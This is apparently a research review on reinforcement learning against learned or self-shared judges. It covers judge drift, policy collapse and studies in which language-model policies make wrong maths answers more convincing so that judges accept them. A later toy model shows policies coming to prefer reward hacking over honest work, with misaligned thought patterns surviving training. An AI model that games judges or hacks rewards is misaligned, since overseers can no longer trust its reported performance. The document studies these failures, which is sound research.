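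The policy trains as before, but the judge updates only once for every 2, 5 or 10 policy updates. Sarr reports results for the setting of 10, where the policy makes ten updates against a fixed judge and the policy's entropy stays above zero for much longer. A run of the same length then contains a tenth as many judge updates, so the higher final agreement may partly mean that the judge has had less time to drift. A longer run would show whether agreement continues to fall.

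**Slower updates with correction.** Sarr also periodically corrected the judge with true quality labels for a random 5% of all sequences, about 205. This mainly improved the judge's ranking of ordinary sequences, because a random 5% sample has a 60% chance of missing all ten of the best ones. Adding the correction raised mean quality by only 0.065 over slower updates alone. Sarr found that correction helped mainly when the judge was also updating slowly.

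**Judge anchored to true quality.** The judge keeps learning from q* throughout training. Sarr treats this as an upper bound, not a practical method. With this judge, the GRU policy can reach a mean quality of 2.214, so the baseline's plateau isn't due to a limit of the sequences or the network.

### The frozen judge is hard to explain

Sarr concludes that training goes better "when the judge changes more slowly than the policy", but a judge that never changes is hardly better than the baseline. Mean quality is 1.594 when the judge updates after every policy update, 1.912 when it updates after every tenth, and 1.610 when it never updates. If these differences are real, quality is highest at some intermediate update rate, and slowing the judge further reduces it.

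The result with the frozen judge also casts doubt on the explanation behind that advice. According to Sarr, drift and entropy collapse together hold back the baseline. Freezing the judge removes drift completely and, Sarr reports, preserves more entropy, yet quality rises by only 0.016.

The two conditions may reach the same quality for different reasons. The baseline may stall because its policy stops exploring, while the policy trained by the frozen pretrained judge may have found the sequence that judge ranks highest, as in the three-answer example. Looking up that sequence's true quality would test the second explanation. A value of about 1.6 would mean the frozen runs reached the sequence, while a much higher value would mean they got stuck before reaching it.

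It is less clear why updating the judge slowly works better than freezing it. Sarr suggests that a frozen judge "stops adapting in ways the policy may need". But a judge that can't see q* gains no new information about quality from the policy's outputs, although it might make better use of what it learned in pretraining. A moving judge could also help by accident, if a change in its preferences pushes the policy away from a mediocre sequence before the policy's entropy runs out. In that case, almost any small disturbance to the rewards might work as well. *The Path Forward* had also suggested rewarding the policy directly for keeping its entropy high, but the experiment doesn't test this. Combining an entropy reward with a frozen judge would show how much of the problem comes from the narrowing search alone.

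Agreement over all 4,096 sequences doesn't predict these outcomes well. Three conditions end with almost identical agreement, between 0.715 and 0.718, yet their mean qualities are 1.610, 1.770 and 1.977, which span nearly the whole range of results without anchoring. The correlation between final agreement and final quality is 0.78 across all seven conditions, but only 0.46 excluding the anchored judge.

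Because ρ gives every sequence equal weight, it can be a very misleading measure of a judge in either direction. A judge that puts the worst of the 4,096 sequences at the top and ranks all the others correctly has a ρ of 0.9985, higher than the anchored judge's, but a policy that maximises its score always produces the worst sequence. A judge that ranks the best 64 sequences correctly at the top and puts the other 4,032 in exactly reverse order has a ρ of −0.91, but a policy that maximises its score produces the best sequence.

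### Agreement on the policy's own outputs

A natural alternative is to measure agreement only on the sequences the policy actually produces, weighted by how often it produces them. The mathematics of a tabular policy supports this. If such a policy follows the exact gradient of R, its true quality changes at the rate

dQ/dt = Σ π(y)²·(r(y) − R)·(q*(y) − Q).

Sequences with almost no probability contribute almost nothing to this sum, however badly the judge ranks them. For the KL-penalised optimum, π(y) replaces π(y)², and the sum becomes the covariance that set the peak in the three-answer example. It is a product of three factors:

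covariance = correlation × spread of the judge's scores × spread of true quality

The spreads are standard deviations, and all three factors refer to outputs drawn from the current policy. Sarr's policy shares parameters between sequences, so neither formula describes it exactly, but rare sequences also have little influence on its gradient.

Judge drift and entropy collapse can each stop progress by reducing factors in the product. Drift on the policy's own outputs lowers the correlation, and if the correlation becomes negative, training reduces quality. Entropy collapse shrinks both spreads towards zero, which stops progress even if the judge ranks the policy's outputs perfectly.

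The product also shows why agreement on the policy's outputs can't predict everything. In the baseline, the policy produces almost only one sequence after iteration 3, so there is hardly anything left to rank. Agreement is useful only when it is measured in the first few iterations and accompanied by the two spreads.

Sarr reports none of these quantities, but summing over the 4,096 sequences would give them at every iteration. If the frozen and slowly updated runs start from the same policy and judge, their covariances can differ only after the first judge update. If this account explains the difference in quality, the slowly updated judge should have the higher covariance soon after that update, despite its lower agreement over all sequences (0.674 against 0.718).

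### What language models add

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured how well two judges performed on a language model's own outputs during training. They trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems with known answers, so they could check the judge against the truth on all 25,600 answers the policy wrote in each run. Both judges used the same 27-billion-parameter model and stayed frozen. One judge used the probability that this model gave to the option "correct". The other added an output layer that the company had trained for making decisions.

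On the policy's own answers, the judge with the extra layer was somewhat better. It scored a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 95.6% of the time, against 94.3% for the other judge. When only one of eight answers to a problem was correct, it ranked that answer highest 59.3% of the time, against 52.3%. The policy it trained scored 76.8% on a test of 500 problems, and the policy trained by the other judge scored 75.5%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to +3.1 points, so the better judge may have made no difference or a fairly useful one. There was only one training run per judge. Both researchers work for the company that built the better judge, although they make no claim about which judge trains a better policy.

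The study's other runs suggest that agreement on the policy's outputs matters a lot when it is low and much less when it is already high. The untrained model scored 72.2%, and training with random rewards raised that only to 72.8%. Training directly on the answer key, which is always right, gave 76.9%, about the same as training with the better judge.

Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all eight were right or all eight were wrong. Their training method compares each answer with its group's average, so better ranking can't help in those groups. In the product above, the spread of true quality is zero for these groups, so the correlation makes no difference.

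Razin and colleagues compared the two kinds of agreement directly. They made their five imperfect reward models by varying how much of the training data came from the policy's own outputs. The one trained only on the policy's outputs ranked 66% of pairs correctly on those outputs and 63% on outputs from other models. The one trained only on other models' outputs ranked 59% correctly on the policy's outputs and 76% on other models'. Reward models that did well on other models' outputs but poorly on the policy's tended to train the policy poorly and to cause reward hacking. A developer who picked the reward model with the best score on a general collection of answers would have picked one of these.

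Even so, neither kind of accuracy predicted well how much true quality rose in the first epoch. The correlation was −0.51 for accuracy on other models' outputs, lower than the −0.28 given earlier for accuracy on the policy's own outputs. Both figures include the judge with compressed scores. Among the five imperfect judges, accuracy on the policy's outputs and reward variance rise together, so comparing those judges can't show which matters more. The success of the combined measure of variance and accuracy fits the idea that training needs scores that both correlate with true quality and are spread out.

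Two earlier studies found that a judge's accuracy is an unreliable guide to the policy it will train. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive relationship between reward model accuracy and policy performance in a synthetic setting. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies, and how well accuracy predicted performance depended a lot on how it was measured. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that language models did best with moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. Sarr's finding that three conditions had nearly equal agreement but very different quality is therefore not unique to small output spaces.

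### How far to trust the differences

The baseline average depends heavily on one bad seed. Sarr says that the ensemble removes this outlier without raising the quality that the other runs reach. That suggests the four good baseline runs ended near the ensemble's average of 1.747, in which case the bad run ended near 0.98, since all five average 1.594. By this rough estimate, slower judge updates beat a typical baseline run by 0.165, about half of the 0.318 difference between the averages. For slower updates with correction, the advantage shrinks from 0.383 to 0.230.

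By the same estimate, luck could easily explain the weaker results. If each baseline run has a one-in-five chance of going badly, five runs will all go well about a third of the time, and their average will match the ensemble's. Sarr tried two ensemble sizes and two reset intervals and reported the better of each. With two independent sets of five runs, the chance that at least one set has no bad run is 55%. Neither result is therefore good evidence that the method works, even as a way of avoiding bad runs. The one-in-five rate is also very uncertain because it comes from one bad run out of five, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

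With slower updates, the average reached 1.912. Avoiding bad runs would bring it only to about 1.75, so at least some runs must have ended at better sequences than the baseline's usual one. But Sarr chose this setting from three, and the setting with correction from six, by their final results, which makes the reported averages somewhat too high. Repeating the chosen settings with new seeds would remove that bias. The best update interval was also the longest Sarr tried without correction, so the ideal interval could be longer than ten policy updates.

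The quality scores also have no natural scale, and Sarr's post doesn't report the highest q* among the 4,096 sequences. It must be at least 2.214, because a policy's average quality can't exceed that of its best output. If the maximum is 2.3, the anchored judge trained a nearly perfect policy and the baseline did reasonably well, but if it is 5, every condition fell far short. Percentage comparisons don't help, since the scale's zero point may be arbitrary. Scoring every sequence once would give both the maximum and the average quality of a random sequence, which would be a sensible zero point.

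Every run used the same quality function, q*, the same size of output space and the same type of network. The post doesn't give the formula for q*, but its form could affect how easily a policy gets stuck. If each token added a fixed amount to the quality, a policy could improve a sequence one token at a time until it reached the best one. If tokens were valuable only in certain combinations, there could be many mediocre sequences that changing any single token wouldn't improve, and an early loss of entropy would do much more damage.

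The collapse may also be unusually severe in this setting. Razin and colleagues note that gradients vanish when a policy almost always gives the same output, but that language models rarely become so predictable.

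## Language models trained against language-model judges

In Sarr's toy model, the judge's scores kept rising after true quality had stopped improving. Several groups have looked for this pattern in language models, mostly on maths and programming tasks, because a program can check the final answers. The groups hide this check from the judge and use it to measure true quality, as Sarr did with q*.

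The six studies below use three kinds of judge. A *fixed* judge keeps its weights throughout training. A *shared* judge is the policy itself, which grades its own answers or votes on them. An *updated* judge is a separate model that trains alongside the policy, as in Sarr's baseline. Only one of the six studies has an updated judge, so most of the evidence comes from setups that resemble joint training, not from joint training itself.

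### Higher pass rates without higher accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used one Qwen3 model as both policy and judge, but doesn't specify whether the judge used the original weights or the newly trained ones. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, graded them without seeing the correct answer, and trained on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. Zhou switched off the policy's reasoning mode, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that could become more convincing.

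On 1,319 test problems, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%, averaged over three seeds. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy was still flat.

The size of this gap depends on how often the policy is right. If a is its accuracy, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers it rejects, then

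pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a)·f − a·m.

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, which is about 0.79 here, and Zhou measured 0.74. On a related set of problems, Zhou let the model reason. It started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 0.09. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but the model gave few of them, so a small gap doesn't show that the judge is reliable.

Zhou also regraded the answers with the untrained model as a fixed judge. On a subset of 128 problems, the share of wrong answers this judge accepted rose from 65% to 89%. Because the judge was fixed, the rise came from the policy, whose wrong answers had become more convincing. Most of the later rise in Sarr's baseline, by contrast, came from changes in the judge.

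In a control run, Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with exact-match rewards and kept everything else the same. The gap no longer grew, so the judge's rewards were responsible for the inflated pass rate. But accuracy rose by only about 0.03 even with correct rewards, so the policy's flat accuracy under the judge is weak evidence that the judge kept it from improving.

Other judges also became more likely to accept the trained policy's wrong answers. Acceptance rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 57% to 77% for the larger Qwen3-14B. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, which accepted an answer only when all three did, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one seed and 65% on average over three. Zhou attributes this to a blind spot that the judges share. But in the seed with 55%, three judges with the same individual acceptance rates would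 have unanimously accepted 47% if their verdicts had been independent, so most of the panel's failure there came from each judge accepting too many wrong answers, and the rest came from the overlap in their mistakes.

Training directly against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, without changing true accuracy. Sarr's ensemble also left most of the problem unsolved.

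Zhou repeated the main experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, using five seeds and 256 test problems for each. In three seeds, the pass rate rose by 0.16, 0.21 and 0.16 from about 0.65. Exact-match accuracy in those seeds did not change significantly from around 0.24, while the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. In the other two seeds, the pass rate fell slightly. With only five seeds, the true frequency of such increases could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

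Answers from the three affected Gemma seeds were also much longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to 40–44%. Length may have influenced the Gemma judge, but it can't explain the Qwen result, because the Qwen policy's accepted wrong answers had become shorter.

### Fixed judges and a control with true rewards

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using separate, fixed judges and no KL penalty. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and came from four model families. Wang tested 12 pairings of policy and judge, with two to four seeds each. The judge was given a problem and a solution and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward was based on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No".

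In all 11 pairings where Wang logged acceptance, the judge accepted more of the policy's answers after training, but accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points on average. Wang measured accuracy on *greedy* answers, for which the model always chooses its most probable next token. Accuracy stayed flat under the 7B Qwen judge and fell under weaker judges. The 0.5B policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% with a 1.5B Qwen judge and to 2% with a 1B OLMo judge, though by the end both judges accepted almost everything it wrote.

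Wang then trained both policies on true rewards, using the same recipe. After 150 steps, the 1.5B policy's accuracy had risen by 0.054, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.096, so the judges' rewards explain this policy's earlier lack of improvement. The 0.5B policy gained 0.022, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.059, so its flat accuracy may reflect the short training recipe. True rewards didn't cause the collapse that the weakest judges did.

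Whether quality was flat depends on how it is measured. The closest equivalent of the toy model's Q is the accuracy of randomly sampled answers, not greedy ones. Under the 3B Qwen judge, sampled accuracy on the held-out problems rose by 0.13 for the smaller policy and 0.23 for the larger one in the first 50 steps, while greedy accuracy barely changed. The policies were giving their greedy answers more often, and those answers were right more often than a random sample. In 11 of the 12 pairings, sampled accuracy rose early in training and later fell, so by this measure the runs show over-optimisation, as the three-answer example did.

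The ordinary wrong answers in these runs also look like simple mistakes rather than strange exploits. For example, the 7B judge accepted a solution to a problem about drawings that was correct until the final sum, where it gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

Wang mainly asked whether the speed at which a judge's errors spread depends on the judge's ability or on the gap in ability between judge and policy. The 0.5B policy reached Wang's main threshold for accepted errors 3.5 times sooner against a 3B judge than the 1.5B policy did against a 7B judge, even though the 0.5B policy was further behind its judge. This is evidence against the idea that a large gap slows the spread of errors. But Wang tested only 12 pairings, too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

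The eventual spread of the errors was more predictable, and had a rank correlation of −0.69 with how well the judge initially separated that policy's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Wang's judges scored a random correct answer above a random incorrect one between 68% and 89% of the time. The fixed judges that Agnihotri and Kapoor tested did so 94% to 96% of the time, and training a policy with one of them worked about as well as training with the answer key. The models and problems were different, but the two studies suggest that a fixed judge can work if it initially separates the policy's own correct and incorrect answers well enough.

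### Why solving the problem first helps

Zhou made the same judge much more reliable by requiring it to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the trained policy's wrong answers, even though it could still see the policy's solution. When Zhou had only told it to recompute the solution before grading, it still accepted 72%.

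Under this rule, a wrong answer passes only if the judge reaches the same wrong answer. If the judge works independently and solves a share s of the problems, it accepts at most 1 − s of wrong answers. Qwen3-4B solved 93%, so the limit is 7%. The measured rate is lower because two mistaken solutions often end in different numbers. A more convincing explanation no longer helps a wrong answer pass, so training doesn't reward the policy for writing one.

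The 72% acceptance rate under the recompute instruction is far above the 7% limit. Zhou concludes that the policy's solution was influencing the judge's verdict and that the judge wasn't working independently. Hiding the solution until the judge had finished gave almost the same result as making the judge commit first. On the full test set, this blind judge accepted 1.0% of the trained policy's wrong answers and 97% of its correct ones.

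Zhou also used the blind judge's verdicts as the training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three seeds, but the policy's accuracy didn't improve. With the Gemma policy, a blind Qwen3-4B judge accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers.

These results come from a favourable case in which the judge in effect supplied a nearly complete answer key. The policy and judge were the same Qwen model, but the policy solved about 20% of the problems and the judge 93%, largely because Zhou had suppressed the policy's reasoning. In the Gemma experiment, the blind judge could also use up to 2,048 tokens with reasoning switched on, while the ordinary judge had 256, so extra computation may account for part of the improvement.

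The method also needs a judge that can solve the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems by taking 16 candidate programs and selecting one that the judge accepted. Making an 8B judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 0.38 to 0.23. For a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64. Essays and advice have no final answer to match, so the rule doesn't apply to them without some substitute.

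### Rewards from the policy's own votes

A policy can also supply its own reward without grading anything. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), the policy answered each maths problem 32 times, and each answer that matched the most common one earned a reward of 1. This counts as a shared judge because there is no separate judge model. The reward changes as the policy changes, but nothing trains the reward to become more accurate.

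Training on the voting reward at first roughly doubled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on three held-out competition sets, and early progress was about as fast as with true answers. On the hardest training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the voting reward jumped. With true answers, accuracy kept improving slowly. After the collapse, the model responded to almost every problem with an essentially random string of tokens followed by the same template answer.

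Always giving the same answer is optimal for this reward, because the policy then always agrees with itself. Entropy measured over complete outputs can miss this behaviour. The text before the answer was highly random, so the entropy of whole outputs could stay high even though the final answers had become almost identical. In Sarr's toy the whole sequence is the answer, so the entropy of outputs and the entropy of answers are the same.

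Shafayat and colleagues also took votes from the untrained model once and used them as fixed labels. Training then remained stable and reached a similar accuracy. In their experiment, continually updating the votes brought little benefit and added the risk of collapse.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a mathematical account of the early gains. The abbreviation RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose the most common answer has probability p, and the current policy serves as the reference for a KL penalty with price β. The formula for the penalised optimum gives its next probability as

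p′ = p·exp(1/β) / [p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p].

Each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by exp(1/β). At β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would reach 64%, 83% and 93% after three rounds, whether it is right or wrong. In real training, one update achieves only part of each round's increase. But He and colleagues prove that if the most common answer stays the same and its probability keeps rising, the policy ends up always giving that answer.

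This explains why accuracy rises when the most common answer is usually correct, but it doesn't by itself explain why the policy ends up giving the same template answer to every problem. If the policy treated each problem separately, accuracy would level off at the share of problems for which the initial vote was correct. To end up with one answer for all problems, the policy must change its behaviour across problems at once, which shared parameters make possible. A toy model with a single prompt leaves out this interaction between problems.

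Experiments by He and colleagues support this interpretation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 600 steps on between 32 and 16,384 problems, again using the model's own votes. Training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, but training on 512 or more led to collapse. With few problems, the policy can settle on a separate answer for each one and then has little left to gain.

They also tried four other rewards derived from the policy's own confidence and varied the main training settings, including the KL penalty. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 steps. Under the voting reward, entropy fell faster than under a reward based on true answers, and the votes matched the true answers less and less often.

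A judge that shares weights with the policy doesn't always fail. He and colleagues tested self-verification on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and where checking an expression is much easier than finding one. The reward became less accurate around step 200 as the policy exploited the model's checks, but its accuracy then recovered, and the policy's true performance kept rising. Sharing weights is therefore less dangerous when the model can check answers much more easily than it can find them.

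### Filtering the training tasks

In some self-play systems, the model also writes its own training tasks. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked in *Survive or Collapse* whether the choice of tasks or the reward matters more for stability. They trained Qwen3-4B in two roles, a proposer that wrote short Python programs and a solver that predicted their output. The solver's reward was based either on the true output, which is a fixed check, or on the share of its 16 answers that agreed, which amounts to a shared judge.

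A filter ran each proposed program twice and kept it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. The researchers repeated the experiment in an artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid program in this language has exactly one output, a whole number, and the model couldn't have learned the language in pre-training.

| Solver's reward | Filter | Python accuracy | Artificial-language accuracy |
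|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| True output | Off | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Agreement | Off | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

Filtering clearly mattered more than the reward on this task. Every reward worked with the Python filter on, but without it even true rewards led to collapse, because the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays numbers.

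The results differed for the artificial language. Without the filter, performance stayed near its starting level with true rewards but fell well below that level with agreement rewards. Pu and colleagues argue that this language rules out ambiguous outputs, which is part of what the filter does. That is reasonable, but it also means that the reward determines the outcome once the tasks are unambiguous.

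Filtering isn't always enough to make agreement rewards safe either. Shafayat and colleagues used maths problems from curated collections with definite answers, and their policy still collapsed. Pu and colleagues used a KL penalty ten times as strong, which may have helped. In their strictly filtered runs, fewer than 1% of new tasks eventually entered the training data, so the model was mostly repeating old ones. This repetition could have had the same stabilising effect as the small training sets in He and colleagues' experiments.

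Pu and colleagues also varied the share of bad programs that got through. At 5%, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on similar test problems hardly changed. Between 20% and 40%, test accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.004. Test accuracy alone would therefore not have revealed the problem at 5%.

### A judge that keeps learning

In self-rewarding language models, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the same model writes answers and judges them. It scores several of its answers and trains on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. In meta-rewarding language models, which Tianhao Wu and colleagues introduced later that year, the model also judges its own judgments.

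Sarr's remark that self-rewarding models stall after three or four rounds refers to work of this kind, but the figure is best treated as unconfirmed. An experiment that ends after three or four rounds can't show whether the model would have kept improving. Rounds also have no standard length. Zhou's contained up to 96 training steps, while other systems use far fewer.

The closest match to Sarr's joint training is J-Zero (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), which has a separate, updated judge. A Challenger writes difficult tasks, a Solver answers them and the Judge scores the answers. *J-Zero* reports that performance rose through all ten rounds. Two earlier systems without an updated judge, R-Zero and G-Zero, peaked after two rounds in the same tests.

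The Judge trains on pairs of answers ranked by assumption rather than by its own scores. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer is assumed to be better than the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver trains to answer well. In the other kind, the model splits a task into parts, solves them separately and combines the results, and the combined answer is assumed to be better than the Solver's direct attempt. These assumptions give the Judge a source of information that Sarr's drifting judge probably lacked.

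Chu and colleagues checked the assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8 as an outside judge. The judge preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's 88% of the time at first and about 66% later. It preferred the combined answer only 21% of the time in the first round, but more than half the time from the fourth round on. If both kinds of pair were equally common, only about 55% of the first round's labels were correct, ignoring ties.

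Chu and colleagues repeated the run with a fixed Judge to measure the benefit of updating it. The two runs performed similarly for three rounds, then the one with the fixed Judge levelled off. With a 4-billion-parameter Solver, the average score on tasks with checkable results was 44.9 before training, 52.7 with the fixed Judge and 54.4 with the updated one. Training with the fixed Judge therefore produced 82% of the gain seen with the updated one. On open-ended writing and instruction tasks it produced 60%, but automatic judges score those benchmarks, so they are weaker evidence of true quality.

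Chu and colleagues think the fixed version stopped improving because the Solver had reached the limit of what that Judge could distinguish. The timing also fits a simpler explanation, that the updated Judge pulled ahead once most of its labels for combined answers were correct. Both explanations could be true. The updated Judge also improved on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, which is the opposite of the drift in Sarr's baseline.

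J-Zero's Judge, however, started as a strong public reward model, so much of its ability to judge quality came from earlier preference data. The ten rounds also contained only 150 Solver updates, while Shafayat and colleagues saw their policy peak after 400 to 600, although the amount of data per update may differ. J-Zero shows that an updated judge can remain useful for longer than two or three rounds, but it doesn't show that the judge would avoid a later collapse.

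Its training schedule resembles the one that worked best for Sarr without correction. The Solver makes 15 updates against an unchanged Judge, then the Judge makes eight. Chu and colleagues didn't vary this schedule, so we can't tell from their results whether slower updates would help a language-model judge.

### Toy findings compared with language models

| Finding in Sarr's toy | Status in language models | Evidence |
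|---|---|---|
| Judge scores rise while true quality stays flat | Seen with shared and fixed judges; not seen with an updated judge | Zhou and Wang found it on maths problems; quality kept rising in the run by Chu and colleagues |
| Quality rises early, then stalls | Partly seen | With voting rewards, Shafayat and colleagues saw an early rise followed by a collapse |
| The judge's agreement with the truth falls during training | Seen with voting rewards; not seen with an updated judge | He and colleagues found that votes became less accurate; the J-Zero Judge improved on an outside test |
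| The policy collapses onto a few outputs | Seen for final answers | The text before the template answer remained random |
| Freezing the judge hardly changes final quality | Not seen | Fixed votes prevented collapse; a fixed Judge did worse than an updated one in J-Zero |
| Using several judges leaves most of the problem | Seen | A unanimous panel of three still accepted most wrong answers |
| Access to the truth gives the best results | Partly seen | True rewards helped Wang's larger policy, but not detectably the smaller one |
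| Results differ greatly between seeds | Seen | Pass rates rose in three of five Gemma seeds |
| Slower judge updates raise quality | Not tested | No study varied the update rate of a separate judge |
| Periodic resets or a few true labels help the judge | Not tested | No study tried either with an updated judge |

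## How the starting policy decides between rewarded behaviours

So far, most of the damage has come from errors in the judge. The starting policy matters too, because more than one behaviour can often earn reward. Two correct answers can earn the same reward, and a trick that fools the judge can earn slightly more than honest work. In July 2026 the alignment research group Geodesic published a toy model with three possible actions, to show how a policy's behaviour before reinforcement learning affects which behaviour it learns.

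### The update for three actions

As in the earlier examples, the policy is tabular and training follows the gradient of the average reward R. The policy's adjustable numbers θ_i are called *logits*. A small increase δ in θ_i raises π_i by δ·π_i·(1 − π_i) and lowers every other π_k by δ·π_i·π_k. Adding up the effects on R and dividing by δ gives

dR/dθ_i = π_i·r_i − π_i·Σ π_k·r_k = π_i·(r_i − R).

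Each logit therefore changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average.

In one of Geodesic's examples, the policy can fail at a task, attempt it honestly or hack it. Honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks, so they earn 0.8 on average. Hacking always earns 1 without completing the task, and failure earns 0. Suppose the policy initially fails at the task 90% of the time, attempts it honestly 9% and hacks it 1%. Its average reward is then 0.082.

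| Action | Reward | Starting probability | Advantage | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0 | 0.90 | −0.082 | −0.0738 |
| Honest work | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.718 | 0.0646 |
| Hacking | 1 | 0.01 | 0.918 | 0.0092 |

Hacking has the larger advantage, but the honest logit grows seven times as fast because the policy works honestly nine times as often.

If training follows the exact gradient from this start, honest work passes 90% at about time 18, where time is the number of updates multiplied by a small learning rate. Hacking rises to 2% as failures become rarer, then falls to about 0.3%. Hacking doesn't overtake honest work until about time 1,800, but soon afterwards the policy does almost nothing but hack. True quality, if it counts only tasks the policy really completes, climbs to nearly 0.8, stays there for most of the run and then drops to zero.

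The reversal happens because the advantage of honest answers shrinks. When nearly all answers are honest, the average reward is close to 0.8, and an honest answer beats the average only if failures are more than a quarter as common as hacks. Failures keep getting rarer, so honest answers eventually stop beating the average, while hacks still beat it by about 0.2.

Starting with a lower probability of hacking delays this outcome but does not prevent it. If hacking had started at 0.1%, with a higher probability of failure making up the difference, it would take about 145 times as long to overtake honest work. That may be longer than any real training run, so the starting policy can still determine which behaviour a developer ends up with.

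### Small batches

Real training estimates the gradient from a batch of sampled answers. Geodesic simulated this with RLOO, a method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in the batch. An action's share of the batch takes the place of its probability, so an action missing from the batch keeps the same logit.

Of the batches of eight sampled from the starting policy above, 43% contain only failures and leave the policy unchanged. Another 4% contain seven failures and one hack. Such a batch raises the hacking logit by 0.125 times the learning rate, about 14 times the exact update, and does not change the honest logit. The policy is then more likely to hack in the next batch, which can raise the hacking logit again.

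Two runs from the same start can therefore end with different behaviours. When two actions have equal rewards and equal starting probabilities, the exact gradient keeps those probabilities equal, but in Geodesic's sampled runs one action tended to become dominant. Larger batches and smaller learning rates reduced the variation between runs. In the hacking example, some starts that led to honest work under the exact gradient led to hacking in a few of the sampled runs, because those runs happened to sample a hack early. A developer who wants to be confident of an honest result therefore needs a safer start than the exact calculation suggests.

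### Two motives for the same behaviour

Geodesic also uses the model to study different motives that earn the same reward. The three options are now patterns of thought: one that usually fails, an aligned one, and a misaligned one that performs as well as the aligned one in training but badly elsewhere. The reward depends only on the resulting action, so each pattern's effective reward is the average reward of its actions in training. Each pattern's logit follows the same rule as before.

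Suppose a policy starts by producing the ineffective pattern 90% of the time, the aligned pattern 6% and the misaligned pattern 4%. In training, the ineffective pattern always fails and the other two always succeed. By the time failures fall to 1%, the policy produces the aligned pattern 91.5% of the time and the misaligned one 7.5%. A second policy that starts with the aligned and misaligned shares swapped ends with them swapped, and its training reward curve is the same. If the misaligned pattern always fails outside training, the first policy succeeds there 91.5% of the time and the second 7.5%.

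This depends on the two motives earning exactly the same reward. A misaligned pattern that occasionally failed in training would earn less reward on average, and enough training would remove it even if the starting policy strongly favoured it.

### Three answers for two equally rewarded outputs

The ratio of aligned to misaligned patterns starts at 1.5 to 1 and grows to about 12 to 1, although training rewards both equally. Whether the ratio grows depends on the training rule.

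Under the plain softmax gradient, the rule used so far, subtracting one logit's rate from the other gives

d/dt log(π_i/π_j) = π_i·(r_i − R) − π_j·(r_j − R).

If both outputs earn r, the right-hand side is (π_i − π_j)·(r − R). The likelier output pulls further ahead as long as r is above average. (If r is below average, the gap narrows.)

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that if two top-reward outputs start with unequal probabilities, the ratio of the larger probability to the smaller keeps rising. They left open whether the less likely output could still keep some fixed share in the end. In this model it can't. With v_i = exp(−θ_i), they show that the difference between the v's of two top-reward outputs never changes, while the v of every worse output grows without limit. The proof needs only one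 more fact, which is that the logit updates always sum to zero. This keeps the product of all the v's constant, so the product for the top-reward outputs must shrink to zero. Since the differences between their v's are fixed, only the smallest v can approach zero. It belongs to the top-reward output that started with the highest probability, which ends up with all the probability unless another top-reward output was tied with it.

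The *natural gradient* measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, rather than the logits. This cancels the factor π_i, so each logit rises at the rate r_i. The log-ratio of two outputs' probabilities then changes at the rate r_i − r_j. If the rewards are equal, this rate is zero and the ratio stays at 1.5 to 1.

At the optimum with a KL penalty, each probability is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), so

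π*(i)/π*(j) = [π_ref(i)/π_ref(j)] · exp((r_i − r_j)/β).

When two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities equals the reference policy's ratio for any β. The natural gradient gives the same result because, after time t, its probabilities are proportional to π_i(0)·exp(r_i·t), which is the KL-penalised optimum for β = 1/t. Training on the plain gradient of the penalised objective ends at the same optimum, but the ratio first shifts towards the more likely output before the penalty brings it back. Stopping early can therefore leave the ratio far from the reference policy's.

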